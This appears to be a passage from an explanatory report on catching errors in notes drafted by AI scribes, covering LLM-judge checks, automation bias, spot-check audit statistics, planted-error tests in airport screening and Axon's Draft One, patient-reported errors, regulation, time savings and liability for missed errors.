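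Bedi and colleagues simulated part of this problem in CARE, a system that uses GPT-5 to label errors in a set of summaries and the smaller GPT-5-mini to look for errors in new ones. The labels determine how cautious the smaller model has to be. The researchers altered the labels so that GPT-5 appeared to miss the same invented content as GPT-5-mini. The system became less cautious because the labels no longer included the errors that the smaller model was missing. The share of hospital discharge summaries with an unflagged invention rose to 27%, above the limit of 15%. For two other kinds of summary, it rose to 16–17%.

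They also had several models write the summaries, including GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and CARE stayed within its limit each time. But GPT-5 had also supplied the labels, so the test would not have counted any kind of error that all these models overlook.

Using a judge from another company should help with mistakes that only one model makes. It probably won't solve the problem with omissions, since the GPT and Gemini models both had it. Several judges may do better than one. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, models checked facts in summaries of cancer research. As the number of models increased, they approved a smaller proportion of the claims that experts considered unsupported. But approval also becomes stricter when more models have to agree, so this doesn't prove that the models tended to miss different errors.

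### Does a clean result make people read less?

If clinicians learn that software has checked a note, they may read it less carefully. Research on automation bias gives good reason to expect this, but none of these studies measured it. Bedi and colleagues list over-reliance as a question for future work. They saw no sign of it in their small trial, but they had specifically asked the clinicians to look for omissions.

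A clean result should not reassure a clinician much. In the example of 1,000 notes, the single prompt passes 883, of which 114 have an omission. An unflagged note therefore has a 13% risk of an omission, compared with 18% before the check.

Even a modest loss of attention could cancel the benefit. In the invented example from the discussion of uncertainty marks, readers catch 35% of errors without help, but with the software they catch 80% of the errors it points out and 20% of the rest. At the pipeline's detection rate of 24.6%, they would catch 35% of omissions, the same as without help. With the single prompt, they would catch 42%. If readers checked unflagged notes as carefully as before, they would catch 46% with the pipeline and 52% with the single prompt.

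A hospital could reduce the risk by showing clinicians only the flags, without labeling the other notes "checked" or similar. Clinicians would still know that the judge was running, so this might not be enough. The hospital could also run the judge after the clinician has finished editing. The clinician would then read the draft without knowing the result, and the judge would look only for the remaining errors.

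## How can an organisation find out what its reviewers miss?

The most direct way for a hospital to find out how many errors remain in its signed notes is a spot-check audit, in which people compare a sample of the notes with their sources. The hospital can't work this out from an LLM judge's flags, because the judge misses errors too.

### How a spot-check audit works

A basic audit has five steps:

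1. The hospital keeps the recording, the transcript and the scribe's original draft until the audit is over.
2. Software picks notes at random from all those that clinicians signed in a given period. If clinicians or managers chose the notes, they might leave out the messy ones.
3. An auditor who was not at the visit checks the note against the source for both commissions and omissions. A written standard defines what counts as an error.
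4. The auditor grades how much harm each error could cause.
5. A second auditor reviews some of the notes again, perhaps one in five, without seeing the first auditor's findings.

The hospital has to set the standard before the audit starts and keep it for later audits. Otherwise the error rate could rise or fall merely because the standard had changed, as it did in the test by Fox and colleagues.

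Reviewers need agreed examples of each severity grade. Physicians at Davis graded errors from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent harm) using their own judgement. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* lists a false statement that a patient was on methadone, a strong opioid, as a 3 and a false statement that a patient had diabetes as a 4. Another doctor might well have reversed the two grades.

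Auditors can compare the original drafts with the signed notes to see which errors the clinicians removed. If they find 60 errors in the drafts and 39 remain in the signed notes, the clinicians removed 21, a detection rate of 35%. Without the drafts, the auditors would know that 39 errors remained but not how many the clinicians had caught.

Axon's Draft One software uses body-camera audio to draft police reports, which officers then edit and sign. The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that the software did not keep its original drafts, so nobody could later establish which parts of a report the officer had written. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a newer setting that keeps them, but the setting is off by default.

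### Missing audio and self-graded notes

If a hospital deletes its recordings after a week, as OLVG does, later audits will miss the speech recogniser's errors even if the transcript remains. If the transcript is gone too, auditors have nothing to check the note against.

A hospital could finish each audit before it deletes the audio. It could also choose visits at random and keep only those recordings for longer, which would limit the number of private conversations it stores. The choice has to be random, because the hospital would learn little about ordinary notes from recordings kept only after a complaint.

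Some hospitals ask clinicians to grade their own notes. In the Davis pilot, physicians needed a median of only 38 seconds to enter their ratings. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes.

But a clinician who has forgotten part of the visit will probably overlook the same error both when signing the note and when grading it. Choosing the notes at random doesn't solve this. The Davis researchers recommend that future studies have several reviewers compare each note with the transcript.

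### How many notes are enough?

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none, because the sample may have missed the faulty notes by luck. If a share p of all signed notes contains an error, the chance that a random sample of n notes contains no faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

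For 300 notes, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. A hospital therefore needs a sample of about 300 notes with no errors before it can claim that fewer than 1% of its notes contain one.

Small audits are much less informative. In the earlier illustration based on the Davis pilot, 3.5% of signed notes still contained a serious error. At that rate, an audit of 20 notes would find no serious errors about half the time.

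The formula also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only a share d, the upper limit rises to 3/(n × d).

| Notes audited, no errors found | Upper limit if auditors catch all errors | If they catch half | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 900 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1% |

If auditors are no better than the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, finding no errors in 300 notes supports only the claim that the error rate is below 3%. Auditors with the source and enough time should do better, but the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues had the source and still missed half of the omissions.

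Most audits will find some errors, and the hospital will then want to know how precise its estimate is. To estimate a rate of about p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate of 5% with a margin of two percentage points requires about 460 notes. Halving the margin to one point requires four times as many, or about 1,800. At 11.4 minutes per review, the average in the study by Bedi and colleagues, 460 notes would take about 87 hours, not counting second reviews.

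Few hospitals have the resources to do this for each clinician. Ten error-free notes from one doctor are still compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, so a hospital-wide audit will rarely show whose notes are the problem.

### Auditing risky visits more often

A random sample may include very few of the visits where scribes are most likely to fail. GPs interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) found that summaries tended to be worse for phone calls, follow-up visits, consultations with several people, and patients who switched between languages. In the census by Fox and colleagues, missing or wrong medicines and allergies were the largest group of errors.

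In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use and found none that compared results by language or demographic group. Ekstrom recommends deliberately including more visits with interpreters or several languages. If the notes from these visits are worse, a hospital can check each stage in turn: the word error rate, whether the software identified the speakers correctly, and what the note left out.

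Auditing extra notes from risky visits distorts the estimate of the overall error rate unless the hospital corrects for them. Suppose clinicians sign 10,000 notes in a month, and 2,000 come from telephone visits, visits with interpreters or visits that changed a patient's medicines. The hospital audits 500 notes, more than half of them from this group.

| Type of visit | Notes signed | Notes audited | Audited notes with an error |
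|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 2,000 | 300 | 36 (12%) |
| Other | 8,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) |

Errors appeared in 40 of the 500 audited notes, or 8%. That overstates the hospital's error rate, because higher-risk visits make up 60% of the sample but only 20% of all notes. The correction gives each group its true share:

20% × 12% + 80% × 2% = 4%

In this example, the overall estimate has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of 500 notes. The margin for the error rate among higher-risk notes is 3.7 points, compared with 6.4 for a simple random sample, which would contain only about 100 of those notes.

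The correction works only if the hospital knows how many notes each group contains and audits some from every group. If it audits only telephone visits, it can't estimate the error rate for other visits.

### Estimating what both auditors missed

When two auditors check the same notes separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many errors neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of a population from two rounds of trapping.

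Suppose one auditor finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second auditor found 18 of the first auditor's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second auditor also found 60% of all errors, there must be 24/0.6 = 40 in total. Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain. In general, if the auditors find a and b errors and share m of them:

estimated total = a × b / m

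This estimate relies on the assumption that one auditor's chance of finding an error is unrelated to the other's. Plausible errors break that assumption, because an error that is hard for one auditor to see is usually hard for the other to see for the same reason.

Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 plausible. Each auditor catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the plausible ones, so each finds 50. On average, both find the same 34, and the formula gives a total of about 74. Together they have found 66 different errors, so the hospital would conclude that about eight remain. In fact, 34 remain, 32 of them plausible.

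A hospital should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. Applying the formula separately to each type of error can help, although the numbers soon become too small to be reliable. It can't help with errors that neither auditor can see, such as plausible speech recognition errors when both work from the transcript, so at least one should listen to the audio.

### Planted errors in airports and police reports

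A hospital can measure reviewers more directly by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports have long done something similar. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report on the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes software that adds a fictional gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Officers who spot too few of these images in a month have to take extra training. TSA also runs about 6,500 tests a year in which it sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items.

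The scores are only useful if the planted threats look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers spotted 88% of the planted threats. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. They included extra images that officers had missed and corrected for this, as in the weighted audit above. From the ratings, they estimated that 34% of the airport's images were unrealistic in some way.

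Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray but only 8% of those showing a bag. Officers who learn to recognise a badly placed image could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

Someone also has to use the results. GAO found that some US airports had not reported their officers' test scores and that TSA did not systematically look for national trends in them.

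Axon offers police departments a version of this test in Draft One. If a department turns it on, the software inserts obviously false sentences into the report, for example about a spy network of trained squirrels or a game of rock-paper-scissors that decides a suspect's fate. Officers can't submit the report until they have deleted these sentences. Few departments seemed interested at first. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn’t use it".

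Removing the squirrels shows that an officer has at least skimmed the text, but it is very little evidence that the officer would notice a plausible error, such as a statement that the software attributed to the wrong person. An officer who leaves the squirrels in has not read that part of the report, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

Draft One's design also makes the test a poor measure of attention. An officer who submits too early gets an error message and can then go back and look for the false sentence. None of the log entries that Axon describes records whether this happened.

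Another optional setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement without checking any facts. EFF reports that, on at least three occasions, a bug let officers bypass the features meant to stop them from submitting unread reports.

### Should hospitals plant plausible errors?

To learn whether clinicians catch plausible errors, a hospital would have to plant some. It could copy errors found in its own audits, for example by halving a dose or deleting an allergy. It should report the results separately for each type of error.

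An error planted in a real note, such as a false dose, could harm the patient because other people use the note to guide treatment. The fictional gun in airport screening does not carry this risk because it appears only on the screen.

Software could remove any planted error the clinician missed as soon as they sign the note. But if the clinician has rewritten the sentence around a planted false dose, the software might not recognise it. The clinician might also act on the dose before signing, or remember it afterwards. Planting an obviously absurd error, such as a mention of squirrels, avoids almost all of these risks, but the organisation would learn almost nothing about whether clinicians catch plausible errors.

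Planting errors is safer in simulated visits, though clinicians who know no patient is involved may read more or less carefully than usual. A hospital would also need many planted errors to judge one clinician, because someone who catches four out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The hospital can also use planted errors to test the auditors safely. It copies notes for the audit, plants errors in some of the copies and never returns the copies to the patients' records. The share of planted errors that the auditors catch is an estimate of d in the formula for the upper limit. If they catch half of the planted errors and find real errors in 5% of notes, the true rate is probably closer to 10%. This correction assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones and the auditors raise no false alarms.

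### Patients as reviewers

Patients were also at the visit, and they may remember things the clinician has forgotten. They know which drugs they take, which side hurts and whether anyone examined them.

The largest study of patients who read their notes predates AI scribes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three US health systems in 2017. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. These are percentages of patients rather than of notes, and 10% of those who had read one note reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more.

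A later doctor could not detect many of the mistakes. Patients reported that their records included examinations that had not taken place and diagnoses they did not have. They also reported an allergy that was missing from the record, though it had caused anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction. One patient found a tenfold dose error in a note that another doctor was using for an infusion.

Smaller surveys found lower rates. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* (2022), 18% of 445 patients had noticed errors, more often wrong information than missing information. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (2021), 12% of 210 patients had. The researchers could not see the records, so they did not know how many errors the patients had missed. Some of the reported errors may have been disagreements with the doctor.

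Patient reports are a poor basis for estimating an error rate. Only 22% of the people Bell and colleagues invited answered the survey. Patients who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were about 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake, and patients without any college education were about 40% less likely than college graduates to do so. Scribes may well make more errors in visits with interpreters, so a hospital that relied on patient reports could get the fewest warnings about some of its worst notes.

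A single report can still reveal an error that everyone else has missed. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes an Australian patient who had agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe. After surgery for kidney stones, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor. Although she had never taken psychedelic mushrooms, the letter said she was taking small doses of them and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney.

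The family doctor had little reason to doubt the letter, because the false claim of drug use came with a medical explanation. The patient was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The mention of mushrooms was apparently an error in dictation or transcription, but the urologist could not determine how it had happened. Someone with the recording, the transcript and the original draft could probably have traced it.

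### Where missed errors go next

Other doctors may copy an error into their own notes, and AI tools that summarise a patient's record may repeat it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before AI scribes.

The researchers had a language model rewrite a passage in each record and make a second version that also mentioned an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each version. When the added diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, 24.6% of cases had it in the summary of the second version but not in the summary of the first. For diagnoses that rarely accompany the illness, the figure was 16.1%. With five other summarising models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

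The summaries almost always presented the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed, but even a possible diagnosis could affect the patient's care. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that 14 contained an unsupported diagnosis. The diagnosis had spread to the summary in seven of these, and in five the clinician thought it was likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

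Standard quality scores did not detectably change when the false diagnosis spread, so a hospital that used them to monitor its AI summaries would have had no warning.

The researchers also added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the records, without planting any errors. This made later summaries slightly worse than adding the same amount of copied human text did. Copied notes that a model had only rephrased had no such effect, so AI wording was not the cause.

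The altered notes were artificial, and the researchers tested only one round of copying, so the rates may not apply to today's records. But some scribes, including the one at OLVG, read the patient's file while drafting. If such a scribe repeats an old false diagnosis in a new note, the record then has two notes that seem to confirm each other. Once an audit or a patient exposes an error, the hospital therefore has to correct the original note and any later notes, letters and summaries that repeat it.

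## What do the rules ask of the person who signs, and is there time to do it?

An audit finds errors after someone has signed the note. Official guidance relies mainly on the clinician to find them first.

### What the guidance requires

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), one of the more specific documents, makes the clinician responsible for the accuracy of anything a scribe adds to the record. The clinician should review the summary, ideally as soon as the visit ends, checking it for hallucinations, missing information, excessive shortening and bias related to the patient's characteristics.

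England's rules are similar. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health services to make sure users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. It also asks for regular audits of the notes but doesn't suggest how many to check. In July 2026, NHS England and the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, sent hospital leaders a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, which repeats that users are responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" a scribe's output. Boards have to make sure staff get training and know how to report incidents.

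In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of them directly about scribes or AI-written records. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record.

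These rules share what Atiku calls a "drafting fiction", in which everyone treats the software's text as provisional until a clinician's approval turns it into a professional record. The term doesn't imply deception. Atiku objects that the rules make checking the main safeguard but don't define it. They don't specify whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's own account, and few discuss how long a careful review should take.

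Taken literally, "true, accurate, and complete" requires the signer to check the draft against the source or remember the visit very well, because reading the draft alone rarely reveals an omission.

Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most by asking for software that flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure until someone has verified it. That would prevent drafts from being used without approval, but the software can't detect whether the reviewer checked the text carefully or just clicked to approve it.

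The errors to look for may also change. Atiku cites a test by an NHS centre in south-west England that found errors in the summaries of every scribe it tried. Accuracy varied over time because suppliers kept updating their software, so a clinician who has learned the typical errors of one version may have to learn those of the next.

Atiku coded all the documents alone and studied what they require, not what hospitals do. Some hospitals may have more precise local policies.

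### What regulators and buyers check first

A scribe can reach a British clinic without the medicines regulator having tested it, though a clinician might reasonably assume that somebody has. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a visit for a clinician to review. Software that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself is a medical device.

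Whether software is classed as a medical device depends on its maker's stated purpose and claims. The same summarising software becomes a device if the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In all five of the MHRA's examples of products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output, so the person who signs is part of the reason these products can avoid device regulation.

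The new ruling departs from NHS England's guidance of April 2025, which, according to Atiku, said that products using generative AI to summarise were likely to be medical devices. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess.

Suppliers to the NHS must still document the clinical safety of their software, and NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers. But the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of 121 products, found that 42% were accessible only by contacting the vendor or arranging a demonstration. It concludes that clinicians may struggle to check whether a tool meets NHS safety standards.

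Ontario did test AI scribes before approving them. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved scribes had made errors.

| Problem in the test notes | Approved scribes |
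|---|---|
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented findings or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Mental health details missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

One of the invented findings was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A later doctor could take this one as the result of an examination.

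The agency could approve these products because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points available, or 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still have passed. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often the scribes make errors in clinics. The responsible minister stressed that the errors happened in testing, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. A consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) argued that newer systems are better. Both points are fair, but the agency approved the products on the basis of these tests. The tests may even have made the products look better than they are, since vendors produced the notes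 out of the evaluators' sight and could have run the recordings several times.

Doctors in Ontario had guidelines on reviewing the notes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether that was feasible. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases because it considered the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria appropriate.

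Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll of 4,039 adults, in which 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch also collected 44 stories that people chose to send in, which can show what goes wrong but not how often. Several patients had noticed errors that a professional had missed. One, who also worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. Stanciuc describes another Healthwatch case, in which the scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

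Healthwatch wants regulators to spell out the duty to check summaries, including how to do it, a gap that Atiku also found. England's health safety investigator has begun an inquiry into scribes in hospitals. It sees signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to reveal new risks, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026).

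### How much time do scribes save?

Physicians have time to check carefully if checking takes less time than the scribe saves. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, the randomised trial of two scribes, 238 physicians used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or, in the control group, no scribe for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX difference could be chance.

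A 9.5% saving on a note that takes five minutes to write is about half a minute. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it would be about a third of the time for each note written with Nabla, or a little over a minute and a half.

Other studies measured savings over a day. Haimovich and Fazel describe a study that compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with about 6,800 who did not, at five US academic health centres. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. Most of the adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. A randomised trial of 66 practitioners found a somewhat larger saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day.

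If a clinician sees 16 patients in eight hours, the 16 minutes saved come to one minute per visit. The table compares that minute with the time needed for different checks, assuming that each visit lasts 15 minutes, people speak at 150 words a minute, and the clinician reads at 250.

| Check | Per visit | For 16 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Play three 20-second passages of audio | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
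| Read a 500-word note once | 2 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Read the whole transcript | 9 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Replay the visit | 15 minutes | 4 hours |

The saving would pay for replaying one visit a day. With 24 shorter visits, it would be only 40 seconds per visit.

The studies measured all the time that clinicians spent on documentation, which should include the reading and editing they already do. The 16 minutes are left over after that, so the figure doesn't show that clinicians have no time to read the note. Only clinicians who now skim the note would need to find another two minutes to read every line.

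Clinicians could therefore use the saved minute for additional checking. If the scribe has source links, a minute is enough to play a few passages, which clinicians could use to check the items that Haimovich and Fazel think they must verify, including medicines, doses, allergies, left and right, and whether a statement is negative. To look for omissions, they would have to read the transcript, which would take nine minutes per visit, far more than the scribe saves.

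Hospitals may also use the saved minute to see more patients, which would leave it unavailable for closer checking. NHS England and the MHRA say in their letter that they expect scribes to help create capacity for more appointments. Haimovich and Fazel advise against automatically filling saved time with appointments before a hospital knows how this affects workload and safety. In the five-centre study, adopters saw only about half a visit more per week, so most of the saved time had not gone into extra visits.

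### Who should answer for a missed error?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a wrong dose in a note, that seems to be the clinician, who knows which dose they chose and can correct the note in seconds. The vendor cannot know what the clinician intended.

Responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to read what they sign, as it did for the Davis physicians who worried about lawsuits. If signing carried less responsibility, clinicians would probably check less, and the hospital, the scribe company and the maker of the language model might blame one another when a false entry harmed a patient.

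The opposing argument is that a duty prevents harm only if people can perform it. The threat of a lawsuit won't help a clinician remember an allergy that a patient mentioned six visits ago. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. Clinicians often don't choose the scribe, decide how long it keeps the audio or set the number of appointments.

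Vendors can also prevent errors across many notes at once, while a clinician who catches an omission corrects only one note. In tests by Asgari and colleagues, revising the model's instructions eliminated major omissions from the sampled notes. By this reasoning, the vendor can often prevent errors with the least effort, even if it knows nothing about a particular patient.

The MHRA's own advice to manufacturers supports this side. The MHRA ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to reduce risk through design first. An instruction to check every note is much like a warning, because any error stays in the draft and someone else has to notice it.

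Each argument is strongest for a different kind of error. It is fair to hold a clinician responsible for signing an obvious error, such as the body temperature of 13.7°C, but much less fair to hold them responsible for signing a note that omits a diagnosis if the hospital has deleted the recording and allows no time for review. The clinician could still refuse to use the scribe, but that choice is realistic only if the hospital leaves time for writing notes by hand. Telling the two kinds of error apart after a patient is harmed would also require the draft and the recording, which many organisations do not keep.

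NHS England calls liability for AI products "largely uncharted" and notes that case law is limited. If nobody else is clearly liable, or the supplier lacks insurance cover, the hospital trust or GP practice may face the claim, because it can't delegate its duty of care to patients. The trust or practice could still sue the supplier, so NHS England advises settling liability in the contract. A hospital may therefore have to pay for an error even though the guidance made an individual clinician responsible for finding it.

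*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports concern in the United States that hard-to-detect errors will lead to lawsuits. Two Australian medical insurers, Avant and MDA National, have published advice for doctors who use scribes. Prictor lists this advice in slides alongside guidance from regulators and professional bodies, and concludes that the obligations fall overwhelmingly on health care providers and services. There seems to be no published court ruling yet on a harmful scribe error that the signer overlooked.

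### Social work and police reports

Patients and doctors usually both want an accurate record. Mondaq's *AI in note taking* points out that Australian patients have a right to see and correct AI-written records. Someone described in a social work or police record may have less chance to correct it, and may disagree with the person who signs it.

A social worker's account of a home visit can influence whether a child stays with their parents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers about AI transcription for a study published in February 2026. One social worker described a tool that had recorded suicidal thoughts although the client had never mentioned any. If the social worker had missed the error, other agencies might have acted on it before the client saw the file. A parent in a custody dispute who objected later could seem to be denying something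 inconvenient.

Relying on the signer is harder to justify in social work than in medicine. Like a doctor, the social worker was at the visit, but the person the record describes is less likely to catch errors the signer misses. The consequences of a false entry can also be harder to reverse.

An officer who signs a police report may even benefit from an error in it. An officer who used force has little reason to correct a draft that makes a suspect sound more threatening than they were. The suspect may not see the report until after being charged, and then perhaps only through a lawyer. But when a report is written from body-camera audio, the recording often survives, and a lawyer with enough time can compare the report with the footage. A patient can't do this once a clinic has deleted its recording.

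Two US states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah requires the report to disclose the use of AI and the officer to certify that they checked it for accuracy. The certification has the same weakness as much of the guidance for doctors, because a signature does not show how carefully the signer read the record.

California also requires disclosure and a signed statement from the officer, but police departments there must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also record which footage the software used. Axon's Draft One does not keep drafts by default, so departments might not have kept them without the law.

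Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer see which sentences the software wrote and whether the officer changed them, though it doesn't make the officer more likely to notice an error. None of the guidance for clinicians described above gives patients a comparable way to find out how a false statement entered their record.
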